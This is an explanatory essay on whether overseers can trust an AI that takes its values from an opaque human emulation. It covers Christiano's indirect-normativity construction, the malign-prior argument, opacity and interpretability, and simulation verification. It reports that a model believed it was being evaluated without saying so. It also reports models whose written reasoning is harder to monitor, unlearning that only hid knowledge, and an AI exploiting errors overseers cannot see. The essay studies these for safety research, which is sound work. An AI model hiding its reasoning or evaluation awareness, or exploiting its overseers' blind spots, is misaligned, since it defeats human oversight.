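# Trusting the value judgments of a simulated person whom no one can interpret

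## An AI that asks a simulated person what is good

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals people want it to pursue, or would want it to pursue after careful reflection. In some proposals, the AI takes its values from a computer model of a human being. To determine whether an outcome is good, it consults the model or works out what the model would answer, then acts on the result. The people in charge do not need to know how the model reaches its answers, but it is harder to establish whether they could ever have good grounds for relying on them.

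An *emulation* is a computer model of one particular person, the *original*, detailed enough to answer questions roughly as that person would. Writers on the subject have mostly had in mind a whole brain emulation, or upload, made by scanning a brain and simulating its parts, but a program that had learned to imitate someone closely enough would serve the same purpose. The *overseer* is the person or group who must decide whether to let the AI act on the emulation's answers. An overseer who works only with the questions and answers, without understanding the emulation's inner workings, uses it as a *black box*.

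Suppose the emulation is of Ana, an experienced judge. A government has money for one of two policies. It can pay for a treatment that will save two hundred people with a rare disease this year, or replace old water pipes, which will prevent perhaps six hundred deaths over the next sixty years, many of them among people not yet born. The overseer asks the emulated Ana to rank the two. The figures are factual predictions, which doctors and engineers can debate using evidence. Her ranking is a *value judgment*, an answer about what is good, right or preferable, and no one can use mortality records to check whether it is right.

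### A goal that points at a process

The AI asks Ana what is good because nobody knows how to write the answer into a program. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on proposals of this kind, compares the task with teaching a computer to tell dog breeds apart. People can recognise a breed, but they could never describe with a programmer's precision how they do it. In ethics, they do not even agree that they know how to do what they want the computer to do. A fixed list of values would also be too rigid, because people revise their moral beliefs in response to new evidence and arguments and would presumably want a machine to do the same.

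*Indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is the strategy of defining an AI's goal as whatever some process would conclude. *Indirect normativity* (2022), a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the values that a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions. For the two policies, programmers using a direct specification might tell the machine to count deaths and give later ones less weight, by a set percentage a year. With an indirect one, they would tell it to choose the policy that Ana would prefer after thinking about the matter for as long as she liked. They can write the second instruction without a view on how much a death in fifty years' time matters, but they do need a view on whether Ana is the right person to ask.

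### Christiano's construction of 2012

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea an exact form in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He set out to write down a goal in mathematics, so that an AI could have it from the moment someone switched it on.

The construction begins with H, a model of one human being. It defines H as whatever model a brute-force search would find to explain data about a particular brain, such as brain scans. The search would need far more computing power than anyone has, but nobody has to run it, because the definition only requires that the search have a definite result.

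To give H somewhere to think, the definition hypothetically places H at a terminal connected to an idealised computer, T, with no limit on its speed or memory. T can be a simple mathematical object, such as a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) or a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. If H carelessly types a command that never finishes, the terminal hangs and the AI's goal is never defined. A rule that stops any calculation after a million years would catch most such accidents, but no fixed limit can be permanent, because H must eventually be free to run calculations of any length.

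H then has centuries, or far longer, to work out what is good. Christiano expected that H would soon use the unlimited computing power to make a pleasant place to work, and then to create colleagues, who might be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. Their views may well change as they deliberate.

At the end H, or the community that H has founded, returns a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible. This number can reflect a detailed moral judgment, because the people inside the simulation can use their computer to work out how the AI behaves in the outside world, in as much detail as they please, and return a high or low number depending on how well it behaves. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* instead describes the output as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The difference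 matters little to an overseer who wants to know whether to trust the result.

The same essay compares the whole definition to letting *n* be the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. That number is definite, and although nobody can find it by counting, a mathematician can say a good deal about its size. In much the same way, the AI would have to reason about what H would conclude without running H.

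Christiano writes in the abstract that he does not think this approach adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without caveats. When he announced the essay on the online forum LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He valued the proposal's precision, which gives critics something definite to object to. He also argued that people under threat of catastrophe should focus on avoiding death and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time, even a hypothetical person.

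*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every simplification in the model of the brain becomes a decision about ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of H. But the capacity to go hungry also seems to be part of what lets people feel for others who suffer, so there is a reason to include it. Someone must also choose whose brain to model, at what age the simulation starts, what surroundings it has and how long it runs. The essay observes that people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has strong intuitions about how long to run a simulation.

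If the search that picks out H favours the simplest program that fits the data, it may pick something other than a model of the person. Mark Xu describes this problem in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) for the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule of prediction that considers all possible programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. A very short program can specify a whole universe with its own laws, and some such universes would contain intelligent inhabitants. If simulating one of these universes were the simplest way to predict a given human, its inhabitants could alter the prediction to suit themselves, and would have a motive to. The argument goes back to Christiano himself. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes how a sceptic came to accept it in part, after first thinking that the rule was simply correct reasoning and so not open to attack. Even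 a reader who doubts that anyone will ever meet such inhabitants can accept the more basic point that a program can fit all the data about Ana without being a model of her.

The general idea has lasted longer than these details. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Cole Wyeth proposes to align an AI by having it imitate a particular human, and names the world around that human as the biggest obstacle. If Ana's answers depend on the morning's news and the program does not receive it, the program must predict the news in order to predict her, and so must model much more than Ana. Wyeth proposes that the learning take place in a very carefully constructed environment, but he is not sure how hard that would be. Christiano later compared two definitions of "good" in Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*. One is what he would judge good after long, idealised reflection, as in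 the 2012 construction. The other is what he would judge good after hearing a detailed explanation of an action's advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Both depend on a human judgment that someone has to trust, but he thought the second much easier to act on, because AI systems could learn to supply the explanations.

### Three ways to give a machine philosophy

A year after Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular writer on LessWrong, compared such designs with the alternatives in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Dai considered an AI powerful enough to determine the long-run future. To know which states of the world are valuable, that AI would need a full solution to moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. It would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, or it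 might repeat the same mistake forever. Dai describes three ways its builders could deal with these open problems, but allows that a real design might mix them.

The builders can solve the problems themselves and write the solutions into the machine, an approach Dai calls normative AI. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without agreeing, and the builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the machine might encounter.

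The builders can program the machine to use the minds of one or more human philosophers as a black box. Dai puts Christiano's construction in this category, and Ana belongs there too. The builders might know every line of the code that runs her, but she is still a black box to them because they do not know what "doing philosophy" is, and so cannot tell from the code whether she is doing it properly.

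They could also take the white-box approach, which is to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai thought this was perhaps the most promising of the three approaches, mainly because so few people had tried it, but was not hopeful about it either.

Dai raised two objections to the black box. The first, a general one, is that "it's hard to test/debug something that you don't understand". The second is that in designs like Christiano's, the AI seems to need superhuman power before it can get any philosophical answers out of the box. Nobody could then test the design safely, because the test would already involve a superhuman AI with unfinished values. It is also unclear what would keep that AI from causing a disaster in the meantime.

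### Could anyone test the box?

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, defended the approach in the discussion under Dai's essay. In his version, the builders include a team of emulated researchers in the AI's definition of its goal. The AI will protect this definition even without knowing what it evaluates to, and will try to find out as a means to achieving the goal. The researchers can take all the time they need, since the AI keeps outside dangers away from them. Dai repeated the objection about order. Such an AI would have to become superhuman just to get enough computing power to run the emulations, and he found it hard to see how anyone could get something so complicated right on the first try.

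Nesov answered that the box consists of humans, and that people could test the box in the usual way once they had developed emulation technology. This splits the task between two teams. One builds an AI whose goal depends on the result of a program, and tests the AI under controlled conditions on simpler boxes whose contents everyone understands. The other prepares the program with the people in it, which involves no AI.

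Dai replied that he had misread the proposal as leaving the invention of emulation to the AI, as Christiano's did. He had once suggested waiting for emulations himself, but had since seen an argument he found fairly convincing that a project that waited would come too late, because AI that borrows from the brain, or crude emulations, would probably arrive before accurate ones. Nesov agreed that waiting was risky in many ways and said he knew of no realistic plan that avoided it.

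So the objection about safety became one about timing. The exchange didn't answer the general objection that it is hard to test what one does not understand, because neither of them discussed what testing an emulated human "in the usual way" would involve. Talking to an emulation would quickly reveal whether it babbled or had lost Ana's memories. It is much less clear how anyone would detect a flawed emulation that talks sensibly, remembers her childhood and agrees with her about every case they have both considered, but disagrees with her on questions new to both of them.

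Christiano and Dai came closer to this in a longer exchange under the same essay, about AI systems that learn to predict what an overseer would approve of. Dai feared that testing such a system would be useless if it was weak, because it could not model the overseer well enough for its answers to reveal anything, and dangerous if it was strong, because a bug might make it run out of control. Christiano thought that systems at or below human ability could already show whether the design worked. He asked Dai whether he could serve a superintelligent alien with very different values nearly as well as if he shared those values. Dai thought he could, as long as he remained less intelligent than the alien. If the alien came to trust him and raised his abilities above its own, he might misunderstand some fine point of its values and act on the mistake, and the alien would have learned little from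 his earlier good conduct.

Christiano's answer depends on whether people can notice a flaw slightly before anyone can exploit it. He knew of no possible flaw that they couldn't notice in time, though he admitted that he might be overlooking some. If he is right, a project can increase a system's power in small steps and repair it along the way. Dai was unpersuaded, and asked how builders who teach an AI to do philosophy without knowing what philosophy is would know that it had learned the real thing, "and not some subtly wrong version". The question applies equally to an emulation and a trained machine. Another participant suggested building several designs and seeing which answers they agreed on. That helps to the extent that the designs fail independently, which ten emulations made from the same scan of Ana would not do.

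### What the overseer must believe

"Can anyone test it?" combines several questions, and the participants in these exchanges were often answering different ones. An overseer who lets the AI act on Ana's ranking of the two policies relies on six claims.

1. The program computes what it is meant to compute. Ana's engineers had a model in mind, and the code has to carry it out. If a fault in the last few lines swaps the labels of the two policies, everything before it can be perfect and the AI will still fund the wrong one.

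2. The emulation answers as the original would on the questions that someone has tested. The overseer can put a few hundred cases to Ana and to the judge separately and compare the replies. The kinds of question on which this has happened make up the *tested range*.

3. The match extends to questions that nobody has tested. The judge may have decided hundreds of cases about contracts and compensation and never one that weighed patients now against people in sixty years' time. Dai's subtly wrong version of philosophy would do its damage here, and so would Xu's program that fits all the data and is something other than Ana.

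4. The errors that remain are rare enough and mild enough. No emulation will match its original perfectly. If Ana sometimes reverses two policies that the judge thinks nearly equal, little follows. If she now and then ranks a famine above a drought, the overseer needs to know how often.

5. The original's judgment, under the conditions of the emulation, deserves the authority that the AI gives it. A perfect copy of a bad judge is a bad judge. Nor do a good judge's merits automatically carry over to a copy that never gets hungry, works alone for a century and knows that it is a program. An early reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if human values are partly selfish, an emulated human might sincerely conclude that the AI should benefit emulations and not the people outside.

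6. The way in which the AI uses the emulation does not concentrate the errors. Suppose that Ana badly overrates one policy in a hundred thousand. When a government brings her two policies of its own devising, the fault will almost never matter. When an AI searches a million policies for the one she would rate highest, about ten of them will be policies that she badly overrates, and the search will tend to pick one of those. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the same complaint about Christiano's construction by way of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it: the best world by a nearly correct standard may look nothing like the best world by the correct one.

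The overseer needs all six claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole set 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the set, the overseer would need to be about 99.1 per cent sure of each claim. Nesov's ordinary testing could plausibly make the overseer that sure of the first two, because people can check them by running the program and questioning the judge. A record of matching answers is at best indirect evidence for the other four, and it is no evidence that the judge's own opinions have authority.

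## What the overseer cannot know, and what interpretation would add

Dai complained that it is hard to test something one does not understand. Philosophers of science have discussed the same difficulty for about twenty years, mostly in connection with climate models and other large simulations. They call it *opacity* and disagree about what it consists of.

Most accounts of opacity start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. Long division is opaque to a child of five and may be clear to the same child at ten. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person who, given their nature, could not know all these elements. A climate simulation is an example, because no person will ever follow every step of it.

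Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, tried to make this more exact by treating a simulation as a very long argument. The starting conditions and equations are its premises, the output is its conclusion, and the relevant elements are the steps between them. A person may have no access to the steps, because the computer produces and discards them faster than anyone can read. Or she may have access to them all but be unable to survey them, meaning check them all in the time she has. The final definition requires both failures, although the reasoning before it treats either as enough. A programmer who knows a computer's circuits and writes a program to print a greeting can justify every step, but hardly any scientific simulation is that simple.

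Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition of opacity and Durán and Formanek's are both too narrow. Humphreys never says how finely to divide a process. A scientist could know all the elements if they were large, such as the state of the whole climate on a given day. Nobody could know them all if they were single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem, since nobody can check the whole calculation by hand however it is divided. But their definition makes opacity another name for the difficulty of verification, which engineers already deal with by running a program on problems with known solutions.

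Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation and found no mistake. She may still be unable to say which earlier values account for a later one, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. So he defines a method as opaque to the extent that competent scientists who have just built and run it find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. His example is a British climate model that predicted a sea level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Someone who understood this outcome could say roughly how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would bring it down to 0.32 metres. Climate scientists mostly have to run the model again to find out.

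Suppose that Ana ranks the treatment above the water pipes. An overseer who understood her answer would know whether she would still give it if the pipes prevented nine hundred deaths, or if they prevented six hundred within twenty years. An overseer who doesn't understand it can ask her about those cases. The earlier question can't influence her new answers, as it might the judge's, because an emulation restored to a saved state doesn't remember it. Beisbart grants that this remedy helps with climate models, but says that it takes a great deal of computing time and usually teaches scientists only the direction of an effect. With Ana, it would usefully show how her answers vary around one question, but the overseer would still have to guess at her reasons.

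### Unread steps, unread reasons and an AI that can read both

An emulation is opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense because it has too many steps for a person to check. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If the program updates each of them once every simulated millisecond, a minute of Ana's thought takes about five quadrillion updates. A person checking one update every second would need about 160 million years. Engineers can handle this in the usual way, by testing the program on small pieces of tissue whose behaviour they know.

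Even with unlimited time, the overseer would find no reasons written among the program's steps. Here Ana differs from a climate model. Beisbart points out that one can explain a simulation's outcome in terms of the hardware, the computations or the model, and that scientists can realistically know the explanation in terms of the model. Climate scientists wrote their model's equations, which describe what they want to understand: temperature, pressure and ice. The equations in Ana's program describe voltages and chemical signals. The overseer can find out exactly why one neuron fired and still not know whether she favoured the patients because she distrusts sixty-year forecasts, because she thinks less of people not yet born, or because the question mentioned the patients first.

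Opacity is relative to a person or system, so an AI that models Ana well may understand her emulation even if the overseer cannot. Christiano's construction requires something like this, because the AI has to work out, without running the simulation, what the simulated human would conclude. The overseer could ask the AI to explain Ana, but would then have to trust an explanation from the system whose conduct Ana was supposed to guide. An AI that understands Ana's errors can also exploit them, and the overseer cannot see those errors.

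Julian Newman, who writes on software and the philosophy of science, holds that opacity is largely the modellers' fault. Durán and Formanek quote his claim that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", since modular design helps people find and correct errors. They reply that good engineering also creates opacity. Programmers hide the details of one layer from those working on the next, so that nobody needs to think about transistors while writing a weather model.

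Whoever is right about ordinary software, Newman's advice applies to only part of an emulation. Engineers can write a tidy, modular simulator that updates neurons according to known rules, and they should, because it makes the first of the six claims much easier to establish. But the simulator only runs the scan. Ana's character is in the scan itself, in a particular pattern of billions of connections that evolution and fifty years of living produced and nobody designed or documented. Anatomists do find specialised regions in brains, but no one has found a separate module for a value such as fairness to future generations that a programmer could take out and inspect. A program that had learned to imitate the judge from her writings would have the same problem, because training would have set its internal numbers without anyone choosing them.

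### The brain of a trusted colleague

By all these definitions, the judge's own brain is also opaque. Neither the judge nor a friend who has worked beside her for twenty years could describe what happens in it when she weighs two policies. If opacity alone ruled out trust, nobody could trust anyone. Someone who objects to black-box use therefore has to name something that supports trust in a colleague and that the emulation lacks.

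One such support is shared biology. People predict each other partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are built alike. Shared biology also makes a colleague's faults likely to be familiar ones, such as tiredness, vanity or prejudice. An emulation made from a scan keeps much of this if the copying went well. But if it went slightly badly, the resulting faults need not resemble any human failing. A simulator that incorrectly models how connections between neurons strengthen over several hours might produce someone who reasons well at nine o'clock and has lost all concern for strangers by five, without seeming tired. A learned imitation has even less claim to this support, because it can give the same answers as the person while working in a completely different way.

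People who have known the judge for years have often seen how she behaves when nobody is testing her, such as how she took a defeat or what she did when she thought no one would find out. But this is evidence about the judge, and it counts in Ana's favour only if Ana is a faithful simulation of her, which is in question. The overseer can get to know Ana too, perhaps quickly if she runs faster than a biological brain, but for most of that time Ana will know that people are watching her.

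A judge is also accountable: she gives her reasons in writing, a higher court can overturn her rulings, and she can lose her post and her reputation. Ana can give reasons too, but it is less clear what she could lose. If the engineers restore her to the same saved state after each question, she never lives with the consequences of an answer, and threatening to switch her off might distort her judgment more than discipline it. A government could hold the engineers liable instead. That would give them a motive to test her carefully, but it would not make Ana take more care with her answers.

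People also limit what they entrust to a colleague. Her mistakes usually reach other people who can object, whereas a powerful AI might act on Ana's mistakes everywhere at once. So an opaque mind can deserve trust, but there are fewer of the usual reasons to trust the emulation, and more would depend on its judgment. One way to make up for this would be to look inside the emulation and find out what she values.

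### Working out values from the mechanism

Mitchell Porter, another contributor to LessWrong, thought that people should not consult simulated humans at all. He complained that plans like Christiano's amount to two imaginary computer functions, one that makes a causal model of a researcher and another that asks the model to solve the problem, and that they leave all the hard questions to those functions. He proposed that scientists first use neuroscience to explain how humans make decisions. They would then isolate the essentials of that procedure and correct it by its own standards, to arrive at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They would build an AI only after that, and it would follow the corrected procedure.

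Porter compared this with building an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm. The builders would start by working out the worm's goals or how it makes decisions, and wouldn't think of delegating the task to simulated worms. He accepted that the human case is far harder and brings in new factors, but saw no difference deep enough to justify delegating the task to simulated humans. He also expected that anyone able to emulate a human brain would already have non-human AI. Another participant replied that they had a workable approach only to the indirect problem, and asked Porter to let them know when he had one to the direct problem. Porter's plan covers what one would need to understand, but not how to recognise a value in a brain.

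Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, suggested training an AI on examples to infer a human's utility function from the program for that human. The AI would look for the utility function under which it is most reasonable to describe the program as an intelligent agent. It would first practise on artificial agents. For each one, the training process chooses a utility function, builds an agent that pursues it, and shows the AI only what the agent does, so the right answer is available from the start. An examiner who cannot factor large numbers can set a factoring exam in the same way, by choosing prime numbers and multiplying them. After enough practice, the AI would apply what it had learned to a human.

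Christiano objected to Kosoy that the learner would need to practise on artificial agents as sophisticated as people, in worlds as rich as the real one. He strongly suspected that powerful AI would arrive before anyone could simulate anything even vaguely human. Kosoy replied that the agents need only be as complex as the AI's own model of a human. Christiano thought that would not be complex enough, because the AI must be unable to tell the agents from people, and it can recognise abilities that it cannot reproduce. For example, it can recognise that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it does not know how to solve one as they do.

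Kosoy replied that the training process can start from a solution, build the puzzle from it, and give the solution to the simulated person. Christiano looked for problems where this fails and proposed random logic puzzles, which look different when a solution has been planted in advance. Kosoy objected that some random puzzles have no solution, so an observer could not tell a perfect solver from one that gives up too soon. Christiano suggested setting a thousand puzzles, about two thirds of them solvable, and requiring the solver to solve at least half of them. They left open whether human abilities are generally more like Sudoku or these puzzles.

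He also pointed out that an AI can have a complete description of someone's values and still be unable to apply it. Suppose that Ana strongly objects to any message containing a secret code. Her preference is definite, but if nobody can tell a coded message from a random one, the AI can't use it to choose between messages or learn from its mistakes. Kosoy conceded that her original condition was too weak and replaced it with a stricter one, which requires the training process to be able to present a situation, wait for the AI's proposal and then estimate how good the proposal is. Christiano agreed that such a method would need that property, but he doubted that human values would allow it. He regarded the approach as a fallback at best.

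His objection about practice cases matters even to an overseer who doesn't want to build Kosoy's system. Any method for finding the values in a mind has to be tested on minds whose values somebody already knows, and for a long time those will be invented minds or minds much simpler than Ana's. An overseer who applies the method to Ana is therefore relying on it outside the range where anyone has tested it. The third of the six claims has the same weakness, so this sort of interpretation moves the problem of trust from the emulation to the interpreter.

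June Ku's 2019 proposal, MetaEthical.AI, makes the missing criterion explicit. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. The AI looks for a decision procedure that has the same structure as the causal processes in a given brain, compresses the brain's behaviour well, and makes the person look as reasonable as possible. Philosophers call this last condition charity. The chosen procedure includes the standards the person uses to decide what to value, and the AI works out what values those standards lead to. The result is only as good as Ku's account of what it is for a brain to have a belief or a value.

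### Why behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that even a good statistician could not recover Ana's values from her choices just by preferring the simplest explanation, no matter how many choices she made. The statistician would also need a condition like charity.

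We can write π for everything Ana would do in every situation, R for what she values, and *p* for the way she turns values into choices, including her errors and biases. From observation, the statistician can learn only that *p*(R) = π. If Ana ranks the treatment above the pipes, she may care more about present patients and reason well, or she may care about all lives equally but have trouble imagining future people. Without some assumption about *p*, almost any R will fit π.

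Some of the pairs that fit are absurd. Ana might be a perfect reasoner whose only wish is to do exactly what she does. She might be a perfectly perverse one, who wishes for the opposite and fails every time. Or she might value nothing and act from blind habit. A preference for simplicity would not remove these explanations. Each consists of a description of π and a few fixed lines of code, and no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of π, because anyone who has the pair can compute π from it. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is probably longer, because it contains extra information about which of Ana's choices are mistakes.

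Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the statistician needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake or as a sign of a real preference, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and largely agree on them. Their theorem concerns only behaviour, so examining the brain could help. A reader of Ana's program might find that she computes something like an expected number of lives and then discounts it, which would rule out blind habit. But the reader could not tell from the program whether the discount belongs to her values or to her errors. Ku's charity condition is one way to decide, and other people would decide differently.

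Black-box use avoids this particular problem because nobody has to separate the values in Ana's answers from the mistakes. The overseer accepts both and relies on her to notice her own mistakes if she has time to reflect. The white-box approach is meant to filter the mistakes out, but someone must first define what counts as a mistake.

### What researchers can read in language models

Nobody has a human emulation to interpret, but researchers have spent years trying to interpret large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A learned imitation of the judge would probably be such a program. Anyone who runs the model can record every number it computes, as they could with Ana, but in both cases the numbers would have no labels showing what they represent.

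Leading teams long hoped to reverse-engineer these models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team at Google DeepMind had turned from this goal to problems with a measurable practical payoff. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, by breaking them into understandable components, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

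Lindsey's reasons for the change apply directly to black-box use. Overseers of language models have relied heavily on reading what a model writes, including the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Ana's overseer, who has only her words, would face the same problem.

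*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. It uses two copies of the model. One receives a snapshot of the model's internal numbers and describes it in ordinary language. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot. When the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention it. An overseer would want to know whether Ana suspects she is being tested, because if she does, she may answer differently when the test is over.

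Other researchers are more hopeful about reading models directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on this too early because they misread their evidence. Early studies found individual neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes these findings to the architecture of an early image model and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements in design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and he believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons usually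 detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score worse on cybersecurity questions, so a tester who sees only their answers would conclude that the training had worked. Looking inside the models, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. For an emulation, interpretation could likewise provide evidence that two systems that now give the same answers have different dispositions, and so may give different answers later.

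Detecting a topic or a suspicion still falls far short of explaining a moral judgment. A neuron that responds to future generations would show that Ana has them in mind when she ranks the pipes, but not how much weight she gives them or whether she would endorse that weight.

### Grounds for trusting the interpreter

Even a much better interpretation tool would face Durán's objection that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2026) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. By Durán's account, it sorted about 95 per cent of them correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently found some real pattern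 in the photographs. Showing which distances between the eyes and which curves of the mouth led to each verdict would still give nobody a reason to believe that a particular man is a criminal.

The same applies to Ana. A perfect readout might show that she put the patients first because she cares more about people who are already alive. The overseer would then know why she made that judgment but could still wonder whether it is right. Interpretation would therefore do little to settle the fifth claim, about the authority of the original's judgment.

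Another difficulty is that the interpreting tool is usually an algorithm too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary of the paper *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, quotes its description of an interpretable predictor as an "exogenous algorithm", one that stands outside the black box and makes the variables at work in it visible. If the overseer may not trust Ana without such a tool, trusting the tool needs justification too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own method, whose training rewards reconstruction but does not explicitly reward a description for being true to the model. Durán prefers to seek grounds for trust outside the algorithm, in the methods and people that have shown it to be reliable.

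A defender of interpretation can accept most of this. Durán himself notes in a footnote that after-the-fact explanations could reveal that Wu and Zhang's network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime, which would be an excellent reason to reject its verdicts. Similarly, a readout that doesn't prove Ana right may still reveal an error, for instance that her ranking depended on which policy came first.

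Researchers can test the tool by planting a known secret in a model and checking whether the tool finds it, before they use it on models whose secrets they don't know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this in an automated test, where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model and did better with the tool than without it. They also confirmed their findings about Claude by independent methods. Suppose that questioning Ana misses one serious flaw in ten and the tool misses one in five. Together they would miss only one in fifty if their failures are independent, but could miss as many as one in ten if they tend to miss the same flaws.

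For an emulation, the planted secret would have to be an altered value. Engineers could change a copy of Ana in a known way, such as making her care less about strangers, and check whether the tool detects the change. Altering the copy raises a moral question, and the test covers only alterations that someone has thought of. But it would give the overseer a reason, independent of Ana's own answers, to believe the tool's readings. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that whoever has to act on a system needs their own reasons for thinking it reliable, and that institutions typically have to divide the work of gathering those reasons. Few overseers could test the tool themselves, but they could ask who had tested it, which alterations it had missed, and whether the people who built Ana had also chosen the alterations.

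## How physicists and climate scientists check their simulations

Engineers have long relied on simulations that nobody can follow step by step, and they use verification and validation to decide whether to believe one. *Verification* means checking that a program correctly computes the model its builders intended. *Validation* means checking that the model matches the real thing well enough for a stated use. Ana's engineers would need verification to show that her program does what they intended, and validation to show that she answers as the judge would on the questions tested.

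### The usual procedure

Suppose engineers want to know how hot the wall of a steam pipe will get. They have an equation for the flow of heat, but they can't solve it exactly for a pipe with an awkward shape. Their program therefore divides the wall into small cells and calculates a temperature for each.

Physicists and climate scientists start by testing the code on problems with known answers. Jebeile and Ardourel point out in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that exact solutions mostly exist for simplified problems, which leave much of the code unused. So engineers also manufacture solutions by picking an answer and working out which problem it solves. For steady heat flow in one dimension, in suitable units, the equation is −u″ = f, where u is the temperature at each point and f is the heat supplied there. If the engineers choose u = sin x, then f must also be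 sin x. They give the program that f and the correct temperatures at the two ends, then check whether it returns sin x. Kosoy's practice agents rely on the same method, since the training process chooses their values in advance.

Next the engineers refine the grid. Suppose the program calculates the temperature at the hottest point as 412 degrees with cells four millimetres wide, 403 with two-millimetre cells and 400.75 with one-millimetre cells. The first halving changed the answer by 9 degrees and the second by 2.25, a quarter as much. Many standard methods should behave like this, because their error shrinks with the square of the cell width. If the pattern continues, the answer will settle at 400, so the finest grid's answer is about 0.75 degrees too high. If the changes shrink at some other rate, the engineers should suspect a fault in the code.

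Mathematicians can prove in advance that some methods will settle on the correct answer. Under the Lax theorem, the error made in a single step must vanish as the steps get smaller, and the calculated values must stay within fixed bounds. But the theorem covers only linear equations, and the equations for a firing neuron are nonlinear.

An answer that settles shows that the program solves its equations. The engineers have to heat a real pipe and measure it to learn whether those equations are the right ones for this pipe. When they can't test the whole system, they test parts of it, or compare their results with those of a program that has already passed such tests. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a program with high confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck, largely because the input data are uncertain. If the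 engineers know how well the metal conducts heat only to within 5 per cent, they should run the program with values across that range and report the spread of results.

Ana's engineers can start by checking their simulation of a simple, inactive nerve fibre, because the voltage spreading along it follows an equation with exact solutions. They can then compare simulated cells and small circuits with recordings from living tissue. Nobody has an equation for a whole brain, so they can't check the full simulation against an exact solution.

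The refinement test is harder to apply to Ana. In a large network, a tiny difference in one cell's voltage may change when the next cell fires, and two runs can diverge as two weather forecasts do. If the engineers halve the time step, Ana may choose different words. They would have to question her many times at each step size to check whether her rankings settle.

Other errors build up slowly. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, and 28 soldiers died. Jebeile and Ardourel trace the failure to the number 0.1, which has no exact binary form and which the software cut off after 24 binary digits. The system measured time in tenths of a second, so the error grew as it ran. A similar fault in Ana's program might not show in an hour's conversation, but it could ruin a construction like Christiano's, in which the simulated human thinks for centuries.

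### More paths than anyone can test

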